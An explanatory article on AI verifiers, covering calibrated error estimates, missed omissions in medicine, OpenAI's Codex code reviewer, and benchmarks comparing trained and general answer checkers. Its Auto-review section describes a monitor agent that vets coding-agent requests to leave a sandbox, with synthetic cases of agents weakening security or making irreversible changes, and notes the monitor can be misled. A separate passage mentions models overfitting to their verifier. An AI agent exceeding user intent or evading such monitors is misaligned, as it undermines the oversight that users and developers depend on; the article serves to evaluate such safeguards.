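So far the verifier has only passed or flagged answers. It could also estimate how likely each answer is to be wrong. These estimates are calibrated if they match what happens, so that about 10% of the answers given a 10% chance of being wrong really are wrong. Suppose a calibrated verifier sorts the chatbot's 1,000 answers like this (the numbers are invented):

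| Estimated chance of being wrong | Answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 700 | 7 |
| 10% | 200 | 20 |
| 73% | 100 | 73 |

The hospital can pass the first group, block the last and send the middle 200 to a pharmacist. If the pharmacist finds all 20 errors there, nurses see 880 answers, of which 7 are wrong. Without the pharmacist, the hospital would have to either pass the middle group and let 27 wrong answers through in total, or block it and lose 180 right ones. But if the estimates are badly calibrated and 5% of the first group is wrong, 35 errors get through without review.

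A hospital can't rely on a verifier's raw confidence scores, but it can test them on cases with known answers. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) first set a limit on the share of verdicts that can be wrong, such as 10%. They then use labelled cases to find the lowest confidence threshold that should keep errors within that limit, with a statistical margin for chance. If the verifier's confidence is below the threshold, it searches the web and judges again. If its confidence is still too low, it gives no verdict, and the case would go to a person.

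In tests on four sets of factual questions, the share of wrong verdicts stayed within the limit for every combination of models, but stricter limits left more answers unjudged. With a 20% limit, a verifier based on Qwen3-14B could judge all the answers on the easier TriviaQA questions and 86% on the harder HotpotQA. With a 5% limit, it could judge only 21% and 2%, so people would have to check nearly everything on the harder set. Searching the web helped a great deal in some cases, raising the share that a smaller verifier could judge at the 20% limit from 7% to 82% on one set of questions.

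The limit covers both kinds of mistake, passing a wrong answer and flagging a right one, so it isn't a limit on e'. A hospital would need to set a separate limit for wrong answers that pass. The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the labelled ones, which may no longer be true if the hospital opens a children's ward or changes its chatbot.

Confidence is least useful for catching errors that two models both make with full confidence, but it still helps somewhat. Gorbett and colleagues took claims that two models had both accepted and ranked them by how close the less certain classifier was to rejecting them. A randomly chosen false claim ranked as more doubtful than a randomly chosen true one up to 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A detector they trained specifically to find shared errors reached 82% on familiar data, but their detection methods reached only 64% to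 66% on new datasets.

### Rare and severe errors

A verifier can catch 90% of errors overall and still miss most of the severe ones. Suppose 95 of the chatbot's 100 errors are minor and 5 could seriously harm a child. A verifier that catches 89 of the minor errors and 1 of the severe ones catches 90% of all errors but only 20% of the severe errors.

There is reason to expect something like this in medicine, because claim-by-claim checking misses omissions, such as the chatbot's failure to ask about other medicines. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested 24 AI systems on medical consultations and found that advice from some could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

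Omissions also seem hard for AI reviewers in other fields. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test in which every system struggled with omissions among 100 errors planted in 10 scientific papers. Planted errors may not resemble the ones researchers make, and the test didn't weight them by how common or important they are.

Letting several models deliberate reduces harmful responses, but a larger share of those that remain are omissions. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) found that groups of leading models gave harmful responses about 14 percentage points less often than single models. Across all the models tested, omissions accounted for 60.4% of the harmful responses from groups and 44.5% of those from single models. Deliberation apparently removed other harmful errors more readily than omissions.

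An average false alarm rate can be just as misleading. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) found that programs for checking mathematical answers against a reference wrongly rejected between 0% and 50% of correct answers, depending on the program and how the answer was written. A hospital's verifier with a similar fault might raise few false alarms overall but reject half the correct answers to one kind of question.

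Developers can report a separate catch rate for severe errors, but in medicine they rarely do. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, reviewed 49 studies and found none that tested whether the judge's scores reflected the severity of errors. Measuring the catch rate reliably requires many severe errors, which are rare. If a test set contains ten and the verifier catches them all, its true catch rate could still be as low as 74%, because a verifier with that rate would catch all ten about one time in twenty.

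## What has been learned from verifiers in daily use?

A verifier in daily use checks far more cases than any test set contains, and its users can ignore it. Much of the evidence comes from software companies, where a verifier reviews each proposed code change before it is merged into the shared code. Programmers already review each other's changes this way, so a company can add a verifier without inventing a new procedure.

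### OpenAI's code reviewer

OpenAI trained Codex, its coding agent, to review code as well as write it. Codex reviews every change that OpenAI's engineers propose and comments on possible bugs. In October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 changes a day from outside OpenAI.

Most earlier AI reviewers received only the changed lines, sometimes with a little of the surrounding code. This is fast, but the reviewer can't see how a change affects the rest of the program. Suppose a programmer changes a function in a hospital's software so that it returns a child's weight in grams instead of kilograms. The new lines look fine on their own. But another file multiplies the result by 15 to get a dose of paracetamol, and the dose for a 12-kilogram child is now 180,000 milligrams instead of 180. To find this bug, the reviewer has to open the other file. If it can also run the code, it can calculate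 a dose and notice the error.

Trębacz and colleagues tested how much this access helps on recent changes to popular open-source projects, and had experienced engineers judge the comments. Given only the changed lines, GPT-5 found many serious problems but raised many false alarms. With the whole codebase and the ability to run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for code review improved the results further. Changing the instructions, by contrast, reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. When told to report everything, GPT-5 catches more bugs, but a smaller share of its flags are correct.

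Even experienced engineers found it hard to judge comments on code they didn't maintain. In a talk about the reviewer, Trębacz described several times dismissing a comment as wrong, then finding after an hour's investigation that it was right.

### When is a comment worth making?

Because checking a comment can take that long, a reviewer shouldn't report everything it suspects. Trębacz and colleagues want comments with the highest expected value, which they define as:

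`P(correct) × C_saved − C_check − P(incorrect) × C_false`

Here C_saved is the cost that a correct comment avoids, C_check is the cost of checking the comment, and C_false is the damage from a false alarm. Two invented comments, with costs in minutes of a programmer's time, show how the rule works:

| Comment | Chance it is right | C_saved | C_check | C_false | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
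| The dose calculator may crash | 50% | 600 | 30 | 60 | +240 |
| A private notebook has a spelling mistake | 99% | 1 | 2 | 60 | −1.6 |

The reviewer should report the crash, which may not exist, and leave out the spelling mistake, which almost certainly does.

Rearranging the formula gives the lowest probability at which a comment is worth making:

`P(correct) > (C_check + C_false) / (C_saved + C_false)`

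For the crash, the threshold is 90/660, or about 14%. If the crash could also injure a child, C_saved would be much larger and the threshold much lower. These values depend on the field and often on the workplace, so someone has to supply them to a general-purpose verifier. OpenAI's reviewer accepts written instructions for each project, which can make it stricter or more lenient.

The formula assumes that every false alarm does the same amount of harm, but in practice the harm grows with the number of false alarms, because people who have seen too many stop reading the comments. OpenAI therefore accepted a somewhat lower catch rate so that a larger share of the flags would be correct.

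### Why the verifier used in training is the wrong one to ship

During training, nobody has to read the verifier's flags, and a false alarm spoils only one practice attempt among many. With C_check at zero and C_false at one minute, the threshold for the crash falls from 14% to about 0.2%. Misses are more serious, because training rewards the faulty code and makes the model more likely to write similar code again. Programmers would eventually switch off a verifier tuned for training because it would make too many doubtful comments. If training used a verifier tuned for programmers, a lot of faulty code would be rewarded.

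An adjustable threshold would solve that part of the problem, but a deployed reviewer would still have to infer what the programmer wanted. Trębacz and colleagues add that a model trained too hard to satisfy its verifier's checks may start writing overly cautious or stylised code. OpenAI therefore trains reviewing for human users as a separate task, even though the same underlying model writes and reviews the code. A single verifier used both to train models and to review code for users may fail at one of these jobs, even though both involve only code.

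Meta has tried to reduce guesswork about the purpose of a code change. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that infers the purpose from the programmer's conversation with the coding agent. The system then summarises what the code does and rates how far that differs from the purpose. On 118 changes, its ratings agreed closely with those of human judges.

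OpenAI has also split reviewing into separate types. Its user guide, *Review GitHub pull requests with Codex*, describes a Security Review that programmers can request alongside the ordinary Code Review.

### Do programmers act on the comments?

OpenAI's code reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led the author to edit the code, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people. The reviewer also caught a smaller share of known bugs in Codex's code than in human code. More than 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive. OpenAI says that fewer accepted changes now need a later bug fix, but gives no figure.

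An edit rate only roughly measures the precision of flags, because programmers may ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one, which OpenAI would count as a success. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more. One interviewee said that people introduce new problems by following AI comments that sound sensible but make no sense.

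Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, independently studied how programmers responded to 54,713 comments by AI code reviewers on open-source Python projects. Programmers marked 54.8% of Codex's comments as resolved, compared with 67.2% for Cursor and 72.9% for GitHub Copilot. The Codex figure is close to OpenAI's own, but programmers can mark a comment as resolved without changing any code. They can also accept the advice without marking the comment as resolved, as they did for 114 of 470 unresolved comments that had received replies. In 112 others they defended the code as a deliberate choice, and in 67 they rejected the comment as incorrect.

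Copilot's higher rate doesn't mean it is better at finding bugs. Only 18% of its resolved comments concerned code that did the wrong thing, compared with 89% of Codex's. Many of Copilot's other resolved comments were about documentation, where a suggestion may be easier to accept.

In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) used a stricter measure on 300 open-source projects. They checked whether a reviewer's proposed replacement code ended up in the finished program, and found that 16.6% of AI suggestions did, compared with 56.5% of human ones. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's figures, because the measure might miss bugs that programmers fixed in some other way, and Codex wasn't among the seven tools that made enough comments to be analyzed separately.

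The AI tools compare better with human reviewers on the number of suggestions adopted than on the percentage. The tools made 88,011 suggestions, and their adoption rate works out to about 14,600 adopted, compared with about 14,500 of the 25,673 that people made. But programmers also had to deal with about 73,000 AI suggestions that they didn't adopt, compared with 11,000 from people. The adopted AI suggestions also added more length and complexity to the code than the adopted human ones.

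*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) found that 45.2% of code changes reviewed only by AI tools were accepted, compared with 68.4% of those reviewed only by people. This is weak evidence against the tools, because people may not have bothered to review changes that were going to be abandoned anyway. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) gives another reason for caution. Much of the research uses the same collection of changes as Chowdhury and colleagues, yet studies reach opposite conclusions about acceptance and reviewing effort depending on which agents and projects they include.

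These figures cover only the comments the tools made, so they don't measure how many bugs the tools missed. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 54% of respondents said that AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time.

### Auto-review

A verifier can also check what an agent is about to do. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands. It needs permission for anything else, including most use of the internet. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that frequent requests for permission can make people less careful. Some users remove all the restrictions, and others approve requests they don't understand. A sizeable minority at OpenAI had approved in advance every command beginning with "python", which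 covers almost anything a program can do.

Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, sends these requests to a second agent instead of the user. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, this agent sees the user's messages, the first agent's actions and their results, and the exact request, but not the first agent's private reasoning. It considers the likely harm and the user's wishes, so it can approve a risky action that the user explicitly asked for. If it denies a request, it gives a reason, and the first agent must find a safer approach or ask the user. Three denials in a row end the attempt.

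OpenAI illustrates the effect of Auto-review with 10,000 Codex actions from its own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed approval. Auto-review approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer alternative after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Without Auto-review, it would have stopped 720 times. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review generally reduces stops by a factor of roughly 200.

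In a separate test, Auto-review approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved themselves. A verifier that approved everything would score 100% on this test, so the researchers also tested Auto-review on dangerous requests. Because these are rare in OpenAI's real traffic, the researchers created synthetic cases in which an agent goes further than the user wanted, for example by weakening security or making a change that can't be undone. Auto-review denied 90.3% of them. The catch rate in daily use could be higher or lower if real cases differ from the synthetic ones.

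Suppose both percentages hold in practice and one request in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 10,000 requests, Auto-review would deny 9 of the 10 dangerous ones and miss one, which could cause serious damage. It would also deny about 90 harmless requests, so about 91% of its denials would be false alarms. Programmers would soon abandon a code reviewer with that false alarm rate. The rate is workable for Auto-review because the total number of false alarms is small and the first agent, rather than a person, deals with more than half of all denials.

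OpenAI doesn't present Auto-review as a guarantee of security. The reviewing agent can make mistakes, including when someone deliberately misleads it, and it reviews only requests to leave the sandbox. OpenAI also didn't design it to stop a model that conceals its aims. For agents that run continuously, OpenAI combines it with sandboxing and other safeguards.

AI may be gaining similar authority over code. In September 2026, the news digest Four Signals ran the headline *OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers’ code*. A false alarm does more harm when the AI can block code, because the programmer can't ignore it.

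### Mistaking a clean check for a guarantee

Adding a verifier can let more errors through if it makes people less careful. Suppose a pharmacist reads every answer from a hospital's chatbot and catches 85 of its 100 wrong answers, so 15 reach the nurses. The hospital then adds a verifier that catches 80, leaving 20 for the pharmacist to find. If the pharmacist still catches 85% of these, only 3 reach the nurses. But if the pharmacist trusts the verifier, skims the answers it passed and catches only 20% of the errors, 16 reach the nurses, one more than without the verifier. The verifier helps here only if the pharmacist catches more than 25% of the errors it misses. Even an attentive pharmacist might find that difficult, since the remaining errors may be the hardest to spot.

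Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance on the code reviewer a serious risk, and Trębacz said in the talk that people at OpenAI were already starting to rely on it. OpenAI tracks how many problems the reviewer misses, and as of late 2025 it had not found over-reliance to be a prominent problem.

Newman and colleagues surveyed developers in mid-2026. Of those who answered, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviewing and 4% said it had made it worse. Yet 46% worried, at least half the time, that their own review had been insufficient after they relied on AI. These figures reflect developers' impressions, not counts of missed bugs, and only about 9% of the people invited took part. Developers who used AI for reviewing had slightly more difficulty keeping up with their workload than those who didn't, perhaps because heavy workloads had led them to use it. Respondents reported helpful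 strategies for most of the problems with AI review, but none for over-reliance.

The people who decide whether to keep a human check may be the most inclined to drop it. In a survey of 5,002 workers who use AI, a third of managers and executives trusted AI over their own judgment, compared with 16.3% of other employees (Batchelder, 2026, *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much*). The question was about AI in general, not verifiers.

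Some of the UK business leaders in Woollacott's report check one AI system with another. Of all the leaders surveyed, 26% said that wrong or misleading AI insights had led to financial losses, and 24% reported damage to their reputation. The survey doesn't separate firms that had used a second AI system from those that hadn't, so it can't show whether the check reduced losses or gave people false confidence. A hospital could test for false confidence by giving its pharmacists practice cases with known errors, marking some as already checked, and comparing how many errors they find in each group.

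## Do models trained to verify judge science answers better than general models?

A verifier can be specialised by training it to check answers or by training it in a subject such as medicine. A model trained on medical texts may never have been trained to check answers, and most models trained to check answers are general-purpose verifiers, meant for many subjects. Researchers have tested the effect of training models to check answers most thoroughly on science questions. From here on, a "trained verifier" is a model trained to check answers, and a "general model" is an ordinary language model that checks answers by following written instructions.

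In these tests, the verifier receives a question, a model's response and a reference answer, and decides whether the response matches the reference. This can be difficult because the same answer can be written in different forms. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the path of a particle that starts at rest and accelerates steadily. The reference answer is y = (2/3)x − 20/3, and the response ends with x = (3/2)y + 10. Both equations describe the same line, because subtracting 10 from each side of the second and multiplying by 2/3 gives the first.

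### What the training adds

xVerify is a family of trained verifiers that most later tests include. To make it, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, collected responses from 19 language models to questions from 24 test sets. GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, labelled each response as right or wrong in two separate rounds. For the training examples, people checked the harder mathematics and the cases where the two rounds disagreed. The researchers then added variants, such as the same formula written in another way, which brought the total to about 43,000 examples.

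The best xVerify model correctly judged 97.5% of new responses to the same kinds of question, and GPT-4o correctly judged 96.95%. The smallest xVerify model, with half a billion parameters, scored 96.85%. The training therefore mostly saves money, since a model small enough to run on an ordinary laptop did about as well as GPT-4o, which cost $13 to $20 for about 6,100 verdicts. These results are weaker evidence that training can make a verifier much better than the best general models, because xVerify learned largely from GPT-4o's labels.

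### Expert-level questions

In the final version of *VerifyBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared trained verifiers and general models on 3,989 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, at the level of university courses and academic competitions. The model QwQ-32B answered all the questions, often at great length. Two people labelled each response, a third reviewed the labels, and 45% of the responses were right.

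The researchers tested six trained verifiers, four of them from the xVerify family, and nine general models. They gave each model either the final answer alone or the whole response. They also limited its output to either 8 tokens, enough for a verdict, or about 4,000, enough to reason first.

When models saw the whole response and could write up to 8 tokens, the best xVerify model (xVerify-9B-C) judged 90.96% of responses correctly, compared with 85.34% for the best general model. But general models that reason before they answer ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the general model Qwen3-14B scored 91.11% and xVerify-9B-C scored 90.86%.

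That difference amounts to about ten questions, so it is effectively a tie. Which model leads also depends on how the subjects are weighted. Li and colleagues describe about 1,000 questions per subject, but their overall scores match their subject scores only if biology has about a quarter of the weight of each other subject. With equal weights, xVerify-9B-C would lead by 90.7% to 89.8%.

Qwen3-14B outscored the other eight general models, which scored between 77% and 85%. These included the larger Qwen3-32B, so a developer who picked the biggest model in the family would have done worse. Training a model to verify answers did not guarantee a high score. The four xVerify models scored between 88% and 91%, but the other two trained verifiers, one of them from the General-Reasoner project, scored only 79% and 82%.

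Although Qwen3-14B and xVerify-9B-C were about equally accurate, they made different mistakes. Qwen3-14B rejected about 6% of the right answers, while the xVerify models rejected 11% to 15%. (The paper's two tables list the xVerify models' figures in opposite orders, so only the range is safe to use.) The catch rate, c, follows from the accuracy and the share of right answers in the test. For Qwen3-14B:

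`0.9111 = 0.45 × 0.9368 + 0.55 × c`

By this calculation, Qwen3-14B caught about 89% of the wrong answers and xVerify-9B-C caught 93% to 96%, depending on which figure in the range is correct. A hospital that most wanted to stop wrong answers getting through would prefer xVerify-9B-C, despite its slightly lower accuracy and extra false alarms.

Li and colleagues describe this as a general pattern. They say trained verifiers are stricter, while general models accept right answers in more forms but also accept more wrong answers. However, they gave every model the instructions written for xVerify, which may have put the general models at a disadvantage.

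### Stronger general models

The general models in *VerifyBench* were open models of modest size. In *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared their own trained verifiers with larger models on a test called VerifierBench. To build the test, they started with over 1.3 million responses and discarded those on which several models easily agreed. People then labelled the disputed cases, and 2,817 went into the test. CompassVerifier-32B judged 90.8% correctly, compared with 81.1% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 80.8% for xVerify-8B. The general models had to give a verdict without reasoning first, which probably made them somewhat less accurate.

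CompassVerifier also had an advantage on its developers' own test, because they trained it on data from the same collection and on the kinds of error they had found there. *SCI-Verifier* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a different ranking on the researchers' own test, SCI-VerifyBench. This test has 2,500 items from mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and general science, and 30% of them are answers rewritten in an equivalent form. OpenAI's GPT-5, which could reason before judging, scored 84.9%, compared with 78.0% for CompassVerifier-32B and 86.3% for the researchers' own SCI-Verifier-8B.

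SCI-Verifier beat GPT-5 by five percentage points in mathematics, physics and biology but trailed it by seven in chemistry. On tests built by other teams, it was 1.2 points ahead on VerifierBench and 0.1 behind on VerifyBench-Hard, which comes from a separate project also called VerifyBench. Matching GPT-5 with only 8 billion parameters is still impressive, but a hospital that can afford GPT-5 would gain little accuracy by switching to SCI-Verifier.

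Access to computational tools may help a verifier more than further training in verifying. In *CoSineVerifier*, Feng, An and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to run Python code and convert units while checking answers. It scored 91.9% on VerifyBench-Hard, compared with 88.7% for OpenAI's o3 and 88.9% for CompassVerifier-32B. A version of the same size without tools scored 85.4%, but the two versions also differed in their training, so the tools may not explain the whole improvement.

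The most recent comparison comes from Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026), in *AutoVerifier*, who tested GPT-5.4-Mini, a small general model from OpenAI, with each test's standard instructions:

| Verifier | Type | VerifyBench-Hard | SCI-VerifyBench | VerifierBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-8B | Trained | 83.1% | 80.2% | 80.8% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | Trained | 87.9% | 86.2% | 90.8% |
| SCI-Verifier-8B | Trained | 90.3% | 86.3% | 93.0% |
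| CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B | Trained, with tools | 91.9% | 89.7% | not tested |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | General | 90.3% | 86.8% | 90.8% |

GPT-5.4-Mini, which had no special training in verifying, matched CompassVerifier-32B, beat it, or came within a few hundredths of a point of it on each of the three tests. Only the verifier with tools was clearly better than GPT-5.4-Mini. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, which might do better.

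Small differences in these scores mean little. The scores for SCI-Verifier and CoSineVerifier come from their own developers, and the test set-up can affect scores more than the choice of verifier. CompassVerifier-32B scored 78.0% on SCI-VerifyBench when Zheng and colleagues ran it, about 85% when Feng and colleagues did, and 86.2% in the table. The labels are also imperfect. Zhao and colleagues examined 80 cases in which their best verifier disagreed with the label, and attributed 53 to labelling problems or ambiguous questions.

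The choice between a specialized verifier and a general model also seems to matter little when the verifier supplies rewards for training. Liu and colleagues trained copies of a small model using different verifiers, then tested them on the 2024 questions of AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians. The copy trained with CompassVerifier-7B scored 21.2%, and the one trained with Qwen3-14B scored 19.8%. A copy trained with a program that matched answers by fixed rules scored 8.9%, so most of the benefit came from replacing the program with either language model.

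### Beyond the training examples

Trained verifiers remain accurate on new questions of a familiar type. Chen and colleagues tested xVerify on seven question sets kept out of training, including responses from four models not used in training. Accuracy fell by only 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points for the verifier models they discuss. But these questions were of the same four types as the training examples: multiple choice, mathematics, short answers and classification.

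The results were much worse on harder questions. In *VerifyBench*, the xVerify models rejected 4% to 6% of correct answers in chemistry but 35% to 46% in mathematics. xVerify's training included mathematics, so training on a subject doesn't guarantee that a verifier will judge it accurately. Qwen3-14B did better but still rejected 20% of correct mathematics answers.

Verifiers' accuracy also depends on the form of the answer. On VerifierBench, xVerify-8B judged 93% of multiple-choice answers correctly but only 67% of formulas and 65% of short texts. Liu and colleagues trained CompassVerifier on many rewritten formulas, but its largest version still reached only 80% on formulas. General models share this weakness. When Zheng and colleagues tested verifiers only on rewritten answers, GPT-5 scored below 50% in mathematics and physics, while SCI-Verifier did substantially better.

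Changing the verifier's instructions can also change its accuracy. Zheng and colleagues tried replacing their own instructions with a set adapted from xVerify's:

| Verifier | VerifyBench-Hard, original instructions | VerifyBench-Hard, new instructions | SCI-VerifyBench, original instructions | SCI-VerifyBench, new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B (general) | 88.7% | 75.4% | 78.2% | 76.7% |
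| GPT-oss-20b (general) | 85.9% | 79.5% | 70.3% | 78.1% |
| CompassVerifier-32B (trained) | 88.3% | 84.7% | 78.0% | 81.0% |
| SCI-Verifier-8B (trained) | 90.3% | 89.7% | 86.3% | 85.5% |

SCI-Verifier hardly changed, but Qwen3-30B lost 13 points on one test, and GPT-oss-20b improved on the other. This is further reason to suspect that the general models in *VerifyBench* could have done better with instructions written for them. Some trained verifiers are even less flexible. When Liu and colleagues gave xVerify the standard instructions for VerifyBench-Hard, it couldn't follow them at all.

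Training on many subjects also doesn't determine what counts as the same answer. Zhao and colleagues note that 1 + 3.14 is wrong when a problem asks for the exact value 1 + π, but may be acceptable in an applied problem. In the nurse's case, a reply of 200 mg against a reference of 180 mg is probably harmless for paracetamol, but an 11% excess of some other drugs might not be. Someone who knows the field has to set the tolerance. Liu and colleagues left numerical questions with unclear tolerances out of VerifierBench, along with proofs and open-ended questions, so it doesn't measure how well verifiers handle them.

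### The verifier already has the answer

The main limitation of all these tests is that the verifier receives the correct answer. If the hospital had a reference answer to every question a nurse might ask, it could show the nurse that answer and wouldn't need the chatbot.

A verifier that is given the reference answer only has to compare two answers. This is probably why the smallest xVerify model could perform about as well as GPT-4o, even though the smaller model would surely fail to answer many of the questions itself. Zheng and colleagues similarly found that larger models weren't consistently better at comparing answers with a reference.

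Model size would probably matter more when a verifier has no reference answer and must rely on its own knowledge. That would favour large general models over small trained verifiers, but none of these tests measured it. A hospital therefore can't use xVerify-9B-C's catch rate of 93% to 96% to estimate how many wrong answers it would stop in clinical use.

A trained verifier could still be useful before the chatbot goes into service. Pharmacists could write reference answers to several hundred typical questions, and the verifier could cheaply grade the chatbot on them after every update. This would give the hospital an estimate of the chatbot's error rate, at least on those questions.

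### A general model first, then a trained verifier

Li and colleagues recommend first using a general model to reject clearly wrong answers while keeping nearly all the right ones, then using a trained verifier to apply its stricter standard to the answers that remain. They didn't test this sequence, but their results allow a rough estimate of how well it would work.

Suppose the hospital's chatbot gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and the hospital has a reference answer for each. If Qwen3-14B and xVerify-9B-C performed as they did in *VerifyBench*, the results would be:

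| Check | Wrong answers passed, of 100 | Right answers rejected, of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B alone | 11 | 57 |
| xVerify-9B-C alone | 4 to 7 | 102 to 137 |
| Both in sequence, independent errors | fewer than 1 | 152 to 185 |
| Both in sequence, correlation of 0.39 | 3 to 4 | 125 to 155 |

The last row uses the average correlation that Kohli found among nine judges. At that correlation, adding Qwen3-14B to xVerify-9B-C would stop only one to three more wrong answers and cause about 20 more false alarms. An answer has to pass both models, so the general model's tolerance doesn't prevent the trained verifier from later rejecting right answers.

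For the same reason, the order of the two checks doesn't affect which answers pass, but it does affect how much computation they take. xVerify writes a single token per verdict. Feng and colleagues found that the Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters wrote about 800 to 930 tokens on average, and Qwen3-14B would probably write a similar number. Running xVerify first would leave only about 770 to 805 of the 1,000 answers for Qwen3-14B to check.

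Zhao and colleagues tested a system that runs narrow checks first and leaves the difficult cases to a general model. They looked for mistakes that GPT-5.4-Mini kept making on 5,000 practice examples and had the stronger GPT-5.5 draft rules to correct them. One rule accepts "6.79" as a match for "6.79 Nm" if the question already specifies newton metres. They turned a rule into code only if it caused no new mistakes on the practice examples.

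Each rule can accept an answer, reject it or abstain, and GPT-5.4-Mini decides when they all abstain. The rules decided 32% of the test cases, and every decision matched the label. Average accuracy over four tests rose from 91.3% to 93.05%, slightly above the best trained verifier on each test. Unlike the sequence Li and colleagues propose, this one doesn't require every answer to pass both checks, so a strict first stage can abstain on right answers it can't recognise instead of rejecting them.

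## Does medical training make a better checker of medical answers?

Two experiments published in 2026 seem to give opposite answers, but they tested models trained for different tasks. In one, a small model trained to check medical claims against research articles did about as well as general models many times its size. In the other, a model trained to answer medical questions was used as a judge, and it approved all 138 outputs that medically trained reviewers had marked as failures.

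### A small model that learned to check

In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a verifier for the narrow job of deciding whether a research article supports a claim. The verifier reads the claim and the article's title and abstract, explains its reasoning, and gives a score from −2 (the article clearly contradicts the claim) to +2 (the article clearly supports it).

General-purpose models supplied all the training data. GPT-4o-mini wrote two claims for each of a million abstracts, one that the abstract should support and one that it should contradict. A search engine paired each claim with ten articles, and GPT-4o-mini scored every pair. Where the articles seemed to conflict on a claim, two stronger general-purpose models also scored the pairs. A pair went into the training set if two of the three models gave it the same score and the third was within one point. This produced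 1.5 million examples.

The researchers used these examples to train two models with 3 billion parameters each. On five sets of medical claims, the models' average accuracy rose from about 51% to 73%. Large general models, including GPT-5, scored between 72% and 74%. A hospital could therefore check answers much more cheaply with the trained models, but no more accurately than with a large general model. This is unsurprising because, as with xVerify, general models wrote the labels.

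The labels were fairly good. Three people with biomedical training scored 100 of the examples separately, then agreed on a score for each. The models' labels matched the agreed scores on 74 examples, compared with 54, 57 and 69 for the three people's own first scores.

The five tests may be too noisy to reveal a better verifier. Two reviewers examined 200 cases in which Med-V1's verdict differed from the answer key, and in 139 they found that the verdict was also acceptable or the claim itself was flawed. The experiment also has no comparison model trained to check claims outside medicine, so it can't separate the effect of training in checking claims from the effect of the medical content.

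Jin and colleagues then used Med-V1 to check about 57,000 statements in published clinical guidelines, each citing a single article. Med-V1 flagged about 5% of them as contradicting their source. Reviewers examined 100 of the flags and confirmed 32. One guideline said that exercising before a knee replacement improved patients' physical function 12 weeks after surgery, but the trial it cited had found no lasting benefit.

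Thus about 32% of the flags marked real errors. Some false alarms arose because Med-V1 is given only the abstract, and the supporting detail may be in the full article. Reading three flags to find one real error is worthwhile for someone auditing thousands of guidelines, but a pharmacist might not tolerate it every day. The reviewers didn't examine the statements that Med-V1 passed, so the share of guideline errors it catches is unknown.

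### A medical model that approved everything

*CLExEval* (Ajmal, Roy and colleagues, 2026) compared diagnoses from a medical model, HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, and a general model, GPT-4o-mini. The test used 40 reports of patients with rare conditions, each in five versions, most of which had some of the clues removed. Two physicians and two senior medical interns scored the outputs on seven qualities, including the accuracy of the diagnosis, the reasoning about alternatives, and the clarity of the writing.

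The researchers collected 142 outputs that scored 0.25 or less out of 1 and gave them to four models to judge. Each judge saw the case, the scoring guide, the output and the correct diagnosis. A score of 0.75 or more from a judge counted as approval.

| Judge | Type | Failures approved |
|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | Medical | 138 of 138 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | General | 126 of 142 (89%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | General | 80 of 141 (57%) |
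| GPT-4o-mini | General | 68 of 142 (48%) |

(Two of the judges gave a few replies that the researchers couldn't score.)

HuatuoGPT caught none of the failures, so a hospital that used it this way would have been no safer than with no verifier. This doesn't show that medical training made it a worse checker. A general model of the same size approved 89% of the failures, so most of the problem may be that small models are poor judges. HuatuoGPT was also worse at diagnosis than GPT-4o-mini, getting 77.5% of the complete cases right compared with 95%. It also gave its own answers higher scores than the other judges gave them.

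The test has other limits. All four judges are small and well behind current models, and the failures come from only 40 unusual cases. Because every output was a failure, the test couldn't measure false alarms, and a judge that rejected everything would have scored perfectly.

The results for separate qualities are more informative than the totals. GPT-4o-mini approved only 15.5% of the wrong diagnoses, but 97% of the outputs with poor reasoning about alternative diagnoses. It had been given the correct diagnosis, so it could spot wrong ones mostly by comparison, but it had no reference answer for which alternatives a good doctor would have considered. A verifier checking an answer to the nurse's question has no reference answer at all, so the 97% is more worrying for a hospital.

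### The same model with and without medical training

A fairer test of medical training would compare two versions of one model. *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's general model Gemma 3 and its medical version, MedGemma, both with 27 billion parameters.

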